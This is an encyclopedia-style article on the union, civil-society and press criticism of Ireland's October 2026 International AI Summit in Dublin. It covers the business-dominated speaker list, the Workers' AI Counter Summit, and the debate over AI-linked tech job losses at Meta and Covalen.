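# Protests and press criticism of Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin, October 2026

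## The summit and what the Irish government wanted from it

The International AI Summit was a one-day conference on artificial intelligence that the Irish government held at the Royal Dublin Society (RDS) in Ballsbridge, Dublin, on Wednesday 14 October 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment organised it, and the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, opened it. Attendance was by invitation only, and the organisers expected about 1,500 people. Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union at the time, and the government treated the summit as a flagship event of its term. Trade unions, protesters, academics and journalists criticised the summit, some over its choice of speakers and others over subjects they thought it neglected.

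### The Council presidency

Ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU law in the Council of the European Union, usually together with the elected European Parliament. The Council's presidency passes to a new country every six months. The country holding it runs the meetings, has a large say in which proposals get time, and drafts the compromises that the other governments accept or reject, but it cannot pass a law alone. Ireland's turn runs from 1 July to 31 December 2026. It is the country's eighth and its first since 2013, according to a March press release from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Ireland’s International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month*.

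The chair gave Ireland influence over rules that apply to many of the companies it was inviting, as Liz Carolan, a fellow at the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press, pointed out five days before the summit. In *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, Carolan (2026) reported that Ireland was then chairing the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including the GDPR, its data protection law. Supporters say the package simplifies the law, while critics see it as deregulation.

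Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, included both the summit and lighter regulation in his programme for Ireland's EU presidency. *Minister Burke sets out Enterprise, Tourism and Employment Priorities*, published by his Department, lists among his priorities less administrative burden on companies, a simpler form of EU company law and a €409 billion European Competitiveness Fund. Ireland would also lead talks on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal meant to encourage investment in computing infrastructure. The summit was to be central to the Department's presidency events.

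The summit was a conference with no power to adopt law. It was separate from the meeting of EU heads of government in Dublin a month later, which *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers. At that meeting, the leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral.

### Organisers, guests and cost

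The summit's website, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *International AI Summit*, listed three conveners: Martin, Burke and Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for trade promotion, AI and digital transformation. Smyth described the event as a personal commitment. Ireland's partner in the summit was the European Commission, the EU's executive.

Burke and Smyth invited their counterparts in other EU governments to the summit by letter in July. Estonia's economy ministry has a copy of the letter in its public document register (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026). The ministers called the summit a "high-security event" and told guests that everyone attending would need accreditation beforehand. People without an invitation could watch a live stream on the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit* page.

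In March the Department spoke of more than a thousand participants, and by June it projected that 1,500 would attend. Its *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* (2026) described them as chief executives, investors, multinationals, public sector leaders and media.

In answer to a parliamentary question from Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats member of the Dáil (the lower house of the Irish parliament), the government said it had allocated €341,000 to the summit from the state's presidency budget (Carolan, 2026, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*). Two other state agencies also contributed, but the government did not disclose how much, so the total public cost was more than €341,000.

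### The slogan, the themes and the speakers

In March the official theme was "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". A month later, in the Department's *Harnessing AI* (2026), it had become "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", and it stayed that way. Both versions are about the economy. The organisers divided the day into three themes:

- Applied AI and sectoral value creation, meaning the use of AI in particular industries and services. The examples were healthcare, life sciences, financial services, manufacturing, agriculture and public services.
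- Infrastructure, under the title "Building Europe's AI Capacity". This took in computing power, semiconductors, quantum technologies, digital connectivity and sustainable energy.
- The AI opportunity ahead, which covered newer developments such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), quantum-enabled systems and changes to the workforce.

The organisers listed "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage" among several strands running across the three themes. On that view, regulation is worth having partly because customers and investors will prefer products they can trust. Someone who thinks of regulation mainly as protection for workers or citizens would justify it differently. In its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), sent in April, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) had asked the organisers to include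 fundamental rights in the programme.

The summit had the format of a large trade conference. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026* page advertised ministerial addresses and keynote speeches, then panels, "fireside chats" and sessions on individual sectors. Companies from start-ups to multinationals showed their products at an accompanying exhibition, the Innovation Spotlight.

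Company executives held most of the speaking slots, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, security and democracy, gave the opening address. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave the morning's keynote. By September the organisers had also listed Michael McGrath, the Irish member of the Commission, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, Cristiano Amon of the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Robert Gentz of the online retailer Zalando. The heads of two Irish companies, the food company Kerry Group and the airline Ryanair, were there too.

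Speakers also discussed the dangers of AI on stage. A co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots" of its potential for harm, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Virkkunen said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermine trust in the technology.

### What the government hoped to gain

Ministers were open about wanting investment. Burke said in March that the summit would "attract further investment" and demonstrate Irish leadership in putting AI to use. Smyth called Ireland "the bridge between Europe and the global tech sector" and hoped the event would confirm the country as the leading destination for new technology companies. By the government's own count, sixteen of the world's top twenty technology companies already have their main EU establishment in Ireland, as do eight of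 the leading providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products run on.

Smyth also wanted to "shape the European agenda on AI at the highest level", and the Department expected the summit to help set Europe's approach to using AI for growth. The summit's influence on European policy is harder to assess than its effect on investment, because a conference has few visible effects on law and the presidency would have given Ireland a voice in the negotiations anyway.

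At home, Smyth's message was about small firms. On the eve of the summit she told her local newspaper, in Anglo Celt's *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), that she hoped small and medium-sized Irish businesses would learn how AI could benefit them. She said they could meet some of the largest AI developers there and hear about funding from Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish companies. She accepted that some people were "cautious" because they feared losing work to AI, but she hoped the change would create new jobs and pointed to a €150 million budget allocation for training in AI and digital skills.

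Ministers also spoke repeatedly about trust. Martin said in June that Europe could lead in responsible AI by "combining innovation with democratic values and public trust". After attending India's AI Impact Summit earlier in the year, Smyth said that success depended on combining fast progress with accountability. In her speech at the Dublin summit, reported in Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an ‘AI-ready nation’* (2026), she said a commitment to "responsible and human-centric AI" would let people enjoy the benefits without "needing to worry" about safety or harms. She also said that governments had an essential role in laying the foundations. The official case therefore included safety, mostly as a condition for wider use of AI.

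### What the government launched on the day

The government used the summit to launch a cabinet subcommittee on AI, the Dublin Declaration and an Enterprise Ireland start-up incubator called Startup Ireland. Martin also announced a forum on the effects of AI in the workplace (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026).

The declaration's full title is the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence. Its official description was "a shared vision" for such AI across Europe. In *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*, the notes to a podcast on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, Kitson (2026) counts six points of agreement. The declaration has a separate section on sovereignty, which in this debate usually means Europe's ability to run its own technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In that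 section, the signatories pledge to "reduce critical dependencies" and to help organisations in Europe keep "effective control" of their data, their knowledge and the capabilities AI gives them.

Smyth signed for Ireland. Italy and Spain are missing from the signature pages, with no explanation in the text. Their absence matters because the document is about a common European course and both countries are among the EU's largest economies.

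A declaration launched at a conference does not by itself create a duty under EU law for a government or a company, because binding EU law takes the form of regulations, directives and decisions. The two sovereignty pledges are also loosely worded. "Reduce" has no figure or deadline attached, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had failed.

The quotations from the sovereignty section and the point about Italy and Spain come from a column by Marie Boran, which Kitson (2026) posted on TechCentral.ie as *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*. Boran complains that the declaration does not define sovereignty or name the country on which Europe depends, which she takes to be the United States. She thinks these omissions suit the host, and cites as evidence a report that the consultancy KPMG wrote for the department that ran the summit. KPMG counted 72 operational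 data centre buildings in Ireland, with 88% of their computing capacity in very large facilities on nine sites. It named Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of the operators.

The US CLOUD Act allows American authorities to compel American providers to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it, so a data centre's location doesn't settle who controls its data, either. Boran adds that the EU has placed its "AI factories", which it builds around supercomputers, in other member states, while Ireland got an "antenna" that supports those sites. She also notes that Smyth signed the pledge to reduce dependencies and then introduced Microsoft's president as keynote speaker.

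The ownership figures are good evidence that Ireland's own infrastructure is largely American, but weaker evidence that the declaration is empty. A government can host foreign data centres and still support European alternatives, and Boran calls Ireland's bet on the multinationals rational and grants that it has succeeded. Her objection is stronger against the declaration's wording, which doesn't define sovereignty or list the dependencies that count as critical, so Ireland can sign it and change nothing about its own position.

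### European AI Innovation Month and the order of events

The summit officially opened European AI Innovation Month, a series of events that the Commission and the Irish presidency organised together. The programme for the month also included an AI in Science Summit, according to *European AI Innovation Month*, a notice from the Czech education agency DZS. The month ended in Brussels on 17 November with the European Apply AI Summit, on AI adoption.

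The main dates, including those of the criticism, were these:

- 17 July: RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that trade unions wanted an invitation to the summit.
- 9 October: Carolan published her analysis of the speaker list.
- 10 and 11 October: members of the Communications Workers' Union held a Workers' AI Counter Summit.
- 14 October: the International AI Summit took place, with protesters and striking public sector workers outside.
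- 14 October: The Irish Times (2026) published an editorial on the summit.
- 16 October: TechCentral.ie published Boran's column on the Dublin Declaration.
- 12 November: leaders from across Europe met in Dublin for the European Political Community, an informal security forum, as Carolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*, reported.
- 13 November: EU heads of government held their own informal meeting in Dublin, with AI on the agenda.
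- 17 November: European AI Innovation Month closed in Brussels.

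## The dispute over who was invited to speak

On 16 July, three months before the summit, the Financial Services Union (FSU), an Irish union for bank and finance workers, called on the government to invite trade unions. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, had said that people from government, industry and research would discuss the future of AI in the workplace on the summit's panels. The FSU's general secretary, John O'Connell, said in a statement that it was "really disappointing" that employees had no place in that discussion, and asked Smyth to let unions "attend and participate fully" (FSU, 2026). RTÉ reported the unions' complaint the next day.

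Part of O'Connell's argument was that employees' jobs were under threat and industry was failing to retrain them. He also cited the FSU's experience. The union had negotiated an agreement with Bank of Ireland on how the bank introduces AI, belonged to an EU-level forum in which unions and banks had agreed on common principles, and had produced research on AI at work with TASC, an Irish think tank. This experience seems the better argument for a speaking slot. Nearly every conference leaves out most of the people its subject affects, but a panel on AI at work is worse informed without someone who has bargained over it.

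Ireland's human rights commission, IHREC, had made a similar request before the unions did. In its April letter, it asked for experts on human rights and equality to be among the speakers and panellists as well as in the audience, and offered to suggest names. IHREC is one of the bodies that Ireland has designated under the EU's AI Act to protect fundamental rights. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, had also written to Smyth to propose a meeting, partly about the summit.

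The commission's director, Deirdre Malone, got no answer to the April letter. Malone (2026), in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*, wrote to the same official on 15 June to say so, and added that she knew of no wider engagement by the Department on the issue. She welcomed the mention of trustworthy AI on the summit's new website but found nothing there about fundamental rights. The Department did not announce its first speakers until 4 June, so it already had the request, with an offer of help, while it was still putting the programme together.

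### How one trade unionist got onto the agenda

The FSU's statement had no visible effect for seven weeks. On 4 September the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) sent its members a circular, *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), saying that the government's summit "does not include any worker representatives". By 9 October, Carolan had found a CWU representative on the official agenda, in a ten-minute slot titled "The Changing World of Work" and shared with Technology Ireland, an employers' group.

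Carolan's two articles give different accounts of what led the organisers to add the CWU. On 9 October Carolan wrote that unions had criticised the summit in July and that the organisers "subsequently" added the CWU. Five days later Carolan reported that this happened after members of a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, challenged the minister in charge over the lack of worker representation. The later article does not name the committee or the minister, quote the exchange, or date the hearing more closely than "a few weeks prior". In *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026), a statement from the eve of the summit, the FSU said that in September it had criticised the lack of union involvement and that it had then lobbied the government, including in a meeting with Smyth.

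These accounts are compatible, but the CWU's circular helps to distinguish between them. The CWU would have known on 4 September if the organisers had offered it a slot, so the July criticism was not enough by itself to change the organisers' minds. They probably changed their minds because of something that happened between then and 9 October. The committee hearing and the FSU's lobbying fit that timing equally well. Carolan's wording establishes only that the hearing came first, not that it was the reason for the change.

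The place went to the CWU, which is a little odd, because the FSU had complained first and the CWU's branch for technology workers was organising a rival event, the Workers' AI Counter Summit. O'Connell had asked in July for attendance and full participation. His union, the FSU, got a delegate's pass, which let it attend but not speak from the stage. He accepted the pass but kept up the complaint. "Unions should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite" to such events, he said. He thought the original plan to go ahead without employees showed the government's priorities on AI.

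Sinéad Gibney, who sat on the committee that challenged the minister, also asked about the spending in a parliamentary question on 29 September. The answer gave the €341,000 figure, or about €227 for each of the 1,500 expected guests. A government that spends public money on a presidency event owes more people an explanation of its guest list than a trade association does for its own event. The figure alone does not show what the money bought or who benefited.

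### Tech Policy Press's count of the speakers

Carolan's article of 9 October is based on Tech Policy Press's count of the speaking slots on the official agenda, sorted by the speaker's affiliation. Executives from companies or business groups held 37 of the 45 slots, or 82%. Three European Commissioners, the Taoiseach, three Irish ministers and the CWU representative held the other eight. Carolan found no academics and no civil society organisations, such as charities, rights groups or campaigns.

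In September, the Irish EU Council Presidency's summit website listed 22 company executives and two Commissioners as speakers and three Irish politicians as conveners, with a note that more names would follow.

| Affiliation | Carolan's count of slots, October | Names on the summit website, September |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 | 22 |
| European Commissioners | 3 | 2 |
| Taoiseach and Irish ministers | 4 | 3 |
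| Trade unions | 1 | 0 |
| Academics | 0 | 0 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 27 |

If the conveners count as speakers, business had 81% of the September list, almost the same share as in October. The two shares need not match exactly, because one column counts people and the other counts slots. Carolan's figure would still have to be badly wrong for business not to have had a clear majority, and nothing in the September list suggests that it is.

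Carolan's count probably leaves out the people who chaired the panels. Mairead McGuinness, a former EU Commissioner, chaired a discussion among executives from companies including Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson, and she does not fit any of the eight slots that Carolan gives to people outside business. Including the chairs might lower the business share somewhat. But McGuinness asked the executives what kind of regulation Europe should pursue, so only companies were answering a question of public policy, which is close to what the critics were complaining about.

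Counting slots also treats them as equal, so the keynote by Microsoft's president counts the same as half of a ten-minute conversation. Measured in minutes, the trade unionist's share of the day was very likely smaller than one in 45.

The business category is also broad. It groups the firms that sell AI with Ryanair and Kerry Group, which mainly buy it, and customers may well want stricter rules or lower prices than their suppliers do. Carolan dealt with this partly by looking at who got the best slots. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent ones, and Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic were among the American companies on panels. The agenda also included major firms with European founders, such as Stripe, SAP and Mistral.

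Speakers' affiliations did not always predict what they would say. A co-founder of Google DeepMind, for example, used the stage to warn about AI's potential for harm. The audience could also hear regulators and companies disagree. Henna Virkkunen had said in September that the European Commission would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American resistance. The White House preferred a voluntary accord with six American AI and chip companies, and Carolan noted that five of the six would be on stage in Dublin. Apart from the CWU's few minutes, however, all the speakers were from business or held public office.

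Carolan gives no comparable figure for other conferences, and 82% might be ordinary for a business event. The figure is more damaging here because the government presented the summit as more than a trade fair. Smyth had hoped to use it to shape Europe's agenda on AI.

### The health panel

Carolan's main example was a panel titled "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care". Its speakers came from the pharmaceutical companies Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi, and from Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of them useful as drugs or food ingredients). The panel included no representatives of patients or health authorities.

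The drug company executives were sensible choices for the "discovery" in the title, since drug companies do much of the work of finding new medicines and can say whether AI speeds it up. But in patient care, hospitals and health services decide which AI tools to buy, doctors and nurses have to work with them, and patients suffer if the tools make mistakes. A drug company executive may know little about how often a hospital's software overlooks a sick person, and has no particular reason to ask what a health service should refuse to pay for. This example is stronger than the overall percentage because it shows that patient care, part of the advertised subject, had nobody to speak for it.

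A speaker from the public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), would have filled only part of that gap. Two days before the summit, Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the trade union Fórsa, made a similar complaint about the HSE's own AI strategy. He said that none of the thirty organisations that had contributed to it represented workers, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). He added that his union was not "in outright opposition to" AI.

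### The missing academics and civil society groups

The lack of academic speakers is awkward for the organisers, because the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union had promised on its event page to bring together "CEOs, investors, innovators and academics", along with political leaders. According to O'Connell, Smyth had also mentioned research when she described the workplace panels. The guest list was not public, so many academics may have attended, but none had a speaking slot. On 3 August, Tech Policy Press had published an opinion piece with a headline in favour of academic scrutiny of the Irish presidency.

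Irish ministers had previously endorsed including civil society in discussions of AI. One attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and afterwards told the Dáil that the countries there had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (Oireachtas, 2023). According to the declaration, companies, civil society and academia will all need to work together on AI safety. Peter Burke, whose Department organised the Dublin summit, had also spoken about discussing approaches to AI with civil society groups, in remarks that RTÉ reported around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

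Other governments hosted those meetings, and Dublin's theme was competitiveness. These differences do not fully explain why Dublin's list had no civil society speakers, since the Irish organisers had made trustworthy governance one strand of the programme.

They could also have foreseen the Irish unions' complaint, which was much like one made about the Bletchley summit three years earlier. Just before that summit, UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, joined more than 100 civil society organisations in calling it "a missed opportunity". According to the federation's *UNI joins call to include workers’ voices at AI Safety Summit* (2023), the groups told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities whom AI affects most, while a few corporations tried to shape the rules.

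Some groups that wanted a different conversation arranged their own events. The Centre for Digital Ethics planned a "complementary public-interest conversation" alongside the summit, about the values and institutions that technology ought to serve. The CWU's technology workers organised a rival event and wrote on its web page, DATA-CWU's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), that workers "should not and cannot be left out" of decisions about AI.

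### The government's case for the list

Neither Carolan's report from the day of the summit nor the FSU's two statements mention a reply from the minister to the committee's challenge. The government came closest to a defence in its earlier statements about the event's purpose. In April the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment described the month of events that the summit would open as "dedicated to accelerating artificial intelligence innovation and deployment". In June it announced the summit's first speakers, Virkkunen and four company executives, and promised "additional high-profile names" (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, 2026). Martin said then that the summit would show off Ireland's role as "a European leader in AI innovation and investment".

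If the aim was to attract investment, the list makes sense, because executives, unlike a patients' group, decide where their companies invest. Ministers had stated that aim, so nobody can fairly accuse them of hiding it. The argument is weaker for the sessions on work and patient care, because the organisers had chosen subjects that go beyond investment. They partly conceded this on work by adding a ten-minute slot for the CWU.

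The organisers of the Counter Summit told Carolan that Irish industrial policy was to "pander to the needs of the tech giants". Critics attributed this to the tax those companies pay, and suspected that it had influenced the choice of speakers. Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, warned in October that the government's latest tax cuts and spending increases made the country more dependent on that revenue. This dependence gives ministers a plausible motive for keeping American technology companies happy, but it is not evidence of how they chose the speakers, and Carolan does not name Apple among the companies taking part.

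On the day, Martin urged critics of the technology to focus on its positives as he announced the forum on AI in the workplace, The Irish Times reported. The forum may give unions a place to be heard, but it came too late to affect who spoke in Dublin. The unions took their case back to parliament, where the FSU was due before the Dáil's AI committee the following week. On 19 October The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Owen Reidy, general secretary of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, was going to ask politicians to give workers a central role as workplaces change. The congress was also worried that "catastrophising" over job losses would undermine efforts to improve the quality of jobs.

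## The Workers' AI Counter Summit of 10 and 11 October

While the FSU lobbied for a place at the government's summit, the CWU's newest branch, the Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), organised its own. It held the Workers' AI Counter Summit at CWU headquarters on Dublin's North Circular Road on 10 and 11 October, the weekend before the official event. Members of the public could also register, and the organisers invited art, music, poetry and film as well as talks and workshops.

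### What the organisers wanted

The slogan, "Workers Against Slopaganda", combines "propaganda" with "slop", a common word for low-quality material made with AI. It targeted what the union called "wild claims and hype-manufacturing" in the technology sector and among policymakers, according to the announcement carried in Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers’ AI Counter-Summit*. Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin, the CWU's head of organising, objected in particular to talk of AI as "inevitable". She said such talk leaves out the people who decide how to use the technology and hides how much more power they have than the workers it affects.

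The organisers said they were not against technology itself. The CWU told members in its September circular that the purpose was "not to oppose technology", and DATA-CWU described the slogan on its web page as "not a blanket rejection" of technology. DATA-CWU went further than the circular by also calling for "refusal of tech products that oppose our social interests", which suggests that workers should be able to refuse some products altogether, as well as negotiate over how their employers introduce them.

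Most of the questions DATA set for the weekend were about control, such as who decides how AI comes into a workplace, what democratic governance of AI would look like, and what kinds of technology workers and communities want. Another question was whether AI is a tool or a product, presumably because people pick up a tool when it helps them, while a company selling a product wants them to use it whether or not it helps them.

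The union's most concrete demand was for collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for a whole workforce. Irish workers may join a union, but the law does not oblige a private employer to negotiate with it. CWU officials called this an "employer veto", and Seán McDonagh, the general secretary, wanted a "radical overhaul" of the system. His deputy, Ian McArdle, said the veto left much of the private-sector workforce with no say in how employers introduce AI. He also said members thought "token representation" at the government's summit would not be enough. The CWU later shared a ten-minute slot there.

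AI gives unions a reasonable argument for bargaining rights, though employers may see it as a new argument for a demand that unions made long before they worried about AI. The FSU's agreement with Bank of Ireland suggests that unions can negotiate over AI with employers that recognise them. Bargaining would do less for the staff of contractors. A union at Covalen, an outsourcing company in Dublin, would negotiate with Covalen, but Covalen's main client, Meta, decides how much work to send it.

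### The speakers and their subjects

DATA advertised four guest speakers, all on a panel called "Organising Against the AI Hype". The best known was probably Paris Marx, a technology writer who presents the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Marx was there to discuss a forthcoming book, *Hyperscale*, about the data centre empires of the largest technology companies and the resources and communities they depend on. A union might care about this because the companies' spending on buildings and chips competes with their spending on staff.

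Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was to speak about data workers, who label text and images, rate AI models' answers and remove harmful material so that models have examples to learn from. DATA wanted their experience to be part of any discussion of AI's future. These workers are easy to overlook because they often work for contractors rather than the companies whose names are on the models. No academic had a speaking slot at the RDS, a short distance from where Birhane worked.

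The third guest, Sonia Fereidooni, is a doctoral researcher at Cambridge and a member of United Tech and Allied Workers, DATA's sister union in Britain. She also belongs to No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against technology companies' contracts with Israel. Her subject was the bid for unionisation that the British union had led at Google DeepMind earlier in the year, and how technology workers can have a say in the systems they build. Having that say is a different aim from protecting jobs. Engineers at a leading AI laboratory may be able to influence what their employer builds because they are hard to replace, whereas a content moderator facing redundancy has very little leverage.

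Layla Wade of the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies, completed the panel. A separate civil society panel, "AI boom, power for whom?", dealt with the social, environmental and human rights effects of AI. One speaker, Misa Norigami of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, had recently been researching data centres. Carolan also listed Oxfam, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh among the weekend's participants.

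According to The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff who also don’t benefit* (2026), speakers complained that employers were using AI to monitor staff who did not benefit from it. Attendees also heard a warning that some sectors, such as the legal profession, were moving to "completely eliminate" a lot of entry-level work. The complaint about monitoring doesn't depend on any forecast about jobs, since employers can watch staff more closely with software that could never replace them.

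Bank and finance workers had expressed similar worries a year earlier. TASC (2025) surveyed more than 600 FSU members and found that 88% expected AI to displace jobs, while 60% felt less secure in their roles than five years before. They also feared stagnant wages and closer oversight by managers. Workers under 35 and those in administrative roles were the most anxious. The survey covered one union's members and measured what they expected, so it is better evidence of anxiety than of job losses.

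John Bohan, one of the organisers, told Carolan that the Counter Summit would be "far more representative" of how AI affects workers and communities than the government's event. He called the wider debate "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests". His own event strongly favoured the other side, since all four guest speakers were critics of the industry. They were a writer, an academic, a doctoral researcher and a campaigner, so Bohan's claim to represent workers depended mainly on the members who answered the call for contributions. However, the organisers were open about taking a side, and the event cost the state nothing.

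The Centre for Digital Ethics offered a milder alternative. Its event was about the values technology should serve, a theme a minister could have endorsed without making commitments to workers.

### Job losses at Meta and Covalen

The subject was topical in Ireland because technology companies had been cutting jobs there all year. In May, Meta told the government that it planned to lay off nearly 350 people in Ireland, and blamed the uncertain economy and advances in AI (Finnerty, 2026, *AI could become "the great divider," warns Gibney*). That was about a fifth of its Irish staff, double the share it planned to cut worldwide. If Meta made all the planned cuts, it would have fewer than 1,500 staff in Ireland, down from 3,000 four years earlier, according to RTÉ.

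Covalen, whose staff moderate content and train AI models for Meta, was cutting about 700 jobs, twice as many as Meta was cutting. One of those staff, Nicholas Bennett, appears in *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. Bennett translated Japanese and French books for almost three decades until machine translation took most of the work. In 2024 he joined a Covalen team that labels data for AI, and at 61 he was losing that job too. TikTok was considering about 300 cuts in Dublin, though it said its restructuring would also create jobs.

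Owen O'Reilly, a Covalen employee and CWU representative, said some of his colleagues had worked on an AI project for Meta without knowing that the system was learning to do the work itself. "We thought it was going to help us with our job", he said in RTÉ's spring report *Canaries in the coal mine*. Most of the Covalen staff were not on high wages, many had come from abroad, and they expected little or no redundancy pay. Covalen said it was consulting and supporting staff in line with its obligations.

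Across the information and communication technology (ICT) sector as a whole, Ireland lost roughly 20,000 jobs in twelve months, and employment in the first quarter of 2026 was almost 11% lower than a year before. Technology accounts for 6.4% of Irish employment but 9.6% of wages, according to RTÉ, so a lost technology job takes more pay out of the economy, on average, than a job lost elsewhere.

Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, told Meta's workers that "the Government will have your back" and said that other employers wanted their skills. Sinéad Gibney, the TD who later asked what the summit cost, complained that each round of cuts had come with weaker protection for workers. Darragh Golden saw unions as the remedy, and argued in *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions* that they had helped workers through industrialisation and automation before.

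### Did AI cause the losses?

The main rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people and are now correcting the mistake. ICT employment in Ireland rose from about 130,000 at the start of the pandemic to nearly 190,000 at its peak. Even after losing 20,000 jobs, the sector would employ about 40,000 more people than before the pandemic. Companies also have a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than admitting they planned badly. Scott Galloway, a business professor at New York University, thinks AI companies encourage fears about jobs out of self-interest.

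Over-hiring does not explain everything, because the Irish peak came around the end of 2024, which is rather late for a correction of pandemic hiring. O'Reilly also described a specific way AI could replace moderators, since a model can learn from their decisions. He has an interest in the dispute as a union representative, and RTÉ found no confirmation that AI was replacing Covalen's staff, directly or indirectly, but he was describing work his colleagues had done.

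AI could also lead to redundancies even if it were no good at the jobs being cut, because a company may reduce its payroll partly to pay for data centres. Meta was cutting staff while investing billions in the technology.

The number of people under 30 working in ICT fell by almost a third between 2023 and 2025, according to a government analysis. The Department of Finance also found that employment of people aged 15 to 29 had grown by 2.4% across the economy since 2023 but had fallen by 4.3% in the sectors at high risk from AI. At first, these figures look like the best evidence against AI, because they are what one would expect if it were taking over the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners.

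However, a company that had over-hired would produce much the same pattern, because it would stop recruiting, existing staff would turn 30, and few younger people would replace them. The high-risk sectors include ICT itself, so the Department's comparison cannot distinguish between the two causes. Separate figures for finance and insurance, which are also exposed to AI but did not have the same hiring boom, would be a better test.

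Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, later said that hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had adopted AI most effectively. But the data suggested that young and mature workers had been affected about equally, according to The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026). If that holds for Ireland, the loss of entry-level jobs is at most part of AI's effect on employment.

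The wider Irish economy was still doing well, with unemployment at around 5%. Fergal O'Brien of Ibec, the main employers' group, said most of its members planned to hire more workers and graduates in 2026. He wanted the government to spend the €2 billion surplus in the National Training Fund, to which employers contribute, on retraining. The recruitment firm Morgan McKinley counted more than 80 new AI-specific job titles in 18 months. Such jobs may make up for the total number lost but still be of little use to a former translator or content moderator.

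The CWU's position contains a tension, because it accused the industry of hype about what AI can do, while Ní Bhrógáin called the Covalen redundancies "the canary in the coal mine" and said that "AI is here". These claims can both be true if managers cut jobs because they believe the hype, and workers at Covalen did doubt the accuracy of the models. But the union would then need different remedies depending on how well the software works. Showing that it works badly may save the jobs, but workers replaced by software that works well need retraining, redundancy pay or a share of the savings.

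### How other unions talked about AI

Kevin Callinan of Fórsa, a large public service union, was more conciliatory. He said his union was not outright opposed to AI and wanted workers to benefit from it, The Irish Times reported. DATA, by contrast, wanted workers to be able to refuse some products. Like Fórsa, the CWU denied being against technology, so the two unions differ more in tone than in principle.

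The Irish Congress of Trade Unions, to which most Irish unions belong, was further from DATA's position. Five days after the government's summit, it warned against "catastrophising" over job losses. The warning is understandable from a union leader, because workers who believe that their jobs will soon disappear have less reason to fight over how those jobs change, and politicians may concentrate on retraining people for other work. But it would have been little help to the staff at Covalen, who were facing redundancy.

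The congress had sounded more worried three years earlier. Its head of social policy, Laura Bambrick, planned to tell an Oireachtas committee that "we need to prepare for technological unemployment", according to The Irish Times' *Policies required to provide for those who lose their jobs* (2023). She also saw "immense opportunities" in AI for safer and more rewarding work, so the change since then may be mostly in emphasis.

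The larger unions also have better access to government. Callinan, Owen Reidy of the congress and Joe Cunningham of SIPTU, another large union, are the three trade union members of the National Economic and Social Council, a state advisory body chaired by the country's most senior civil servant. In April the council published its own study of AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026). Unions with seats on such bodies, and with employers who already negotiate with them, have less need of a counter summit than DATA, which organises in an industry where many employers do not recognise unions.

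### The Taoiseach's answer and the workplace forum

Micheál Martin responded to fears about jobs on 14 October, at the government's summit. He said AI would not cause "displacement" in the public service, and that Ireland should embrace the technology's possibilities without "compromising on our core values", The Irish Times reported.

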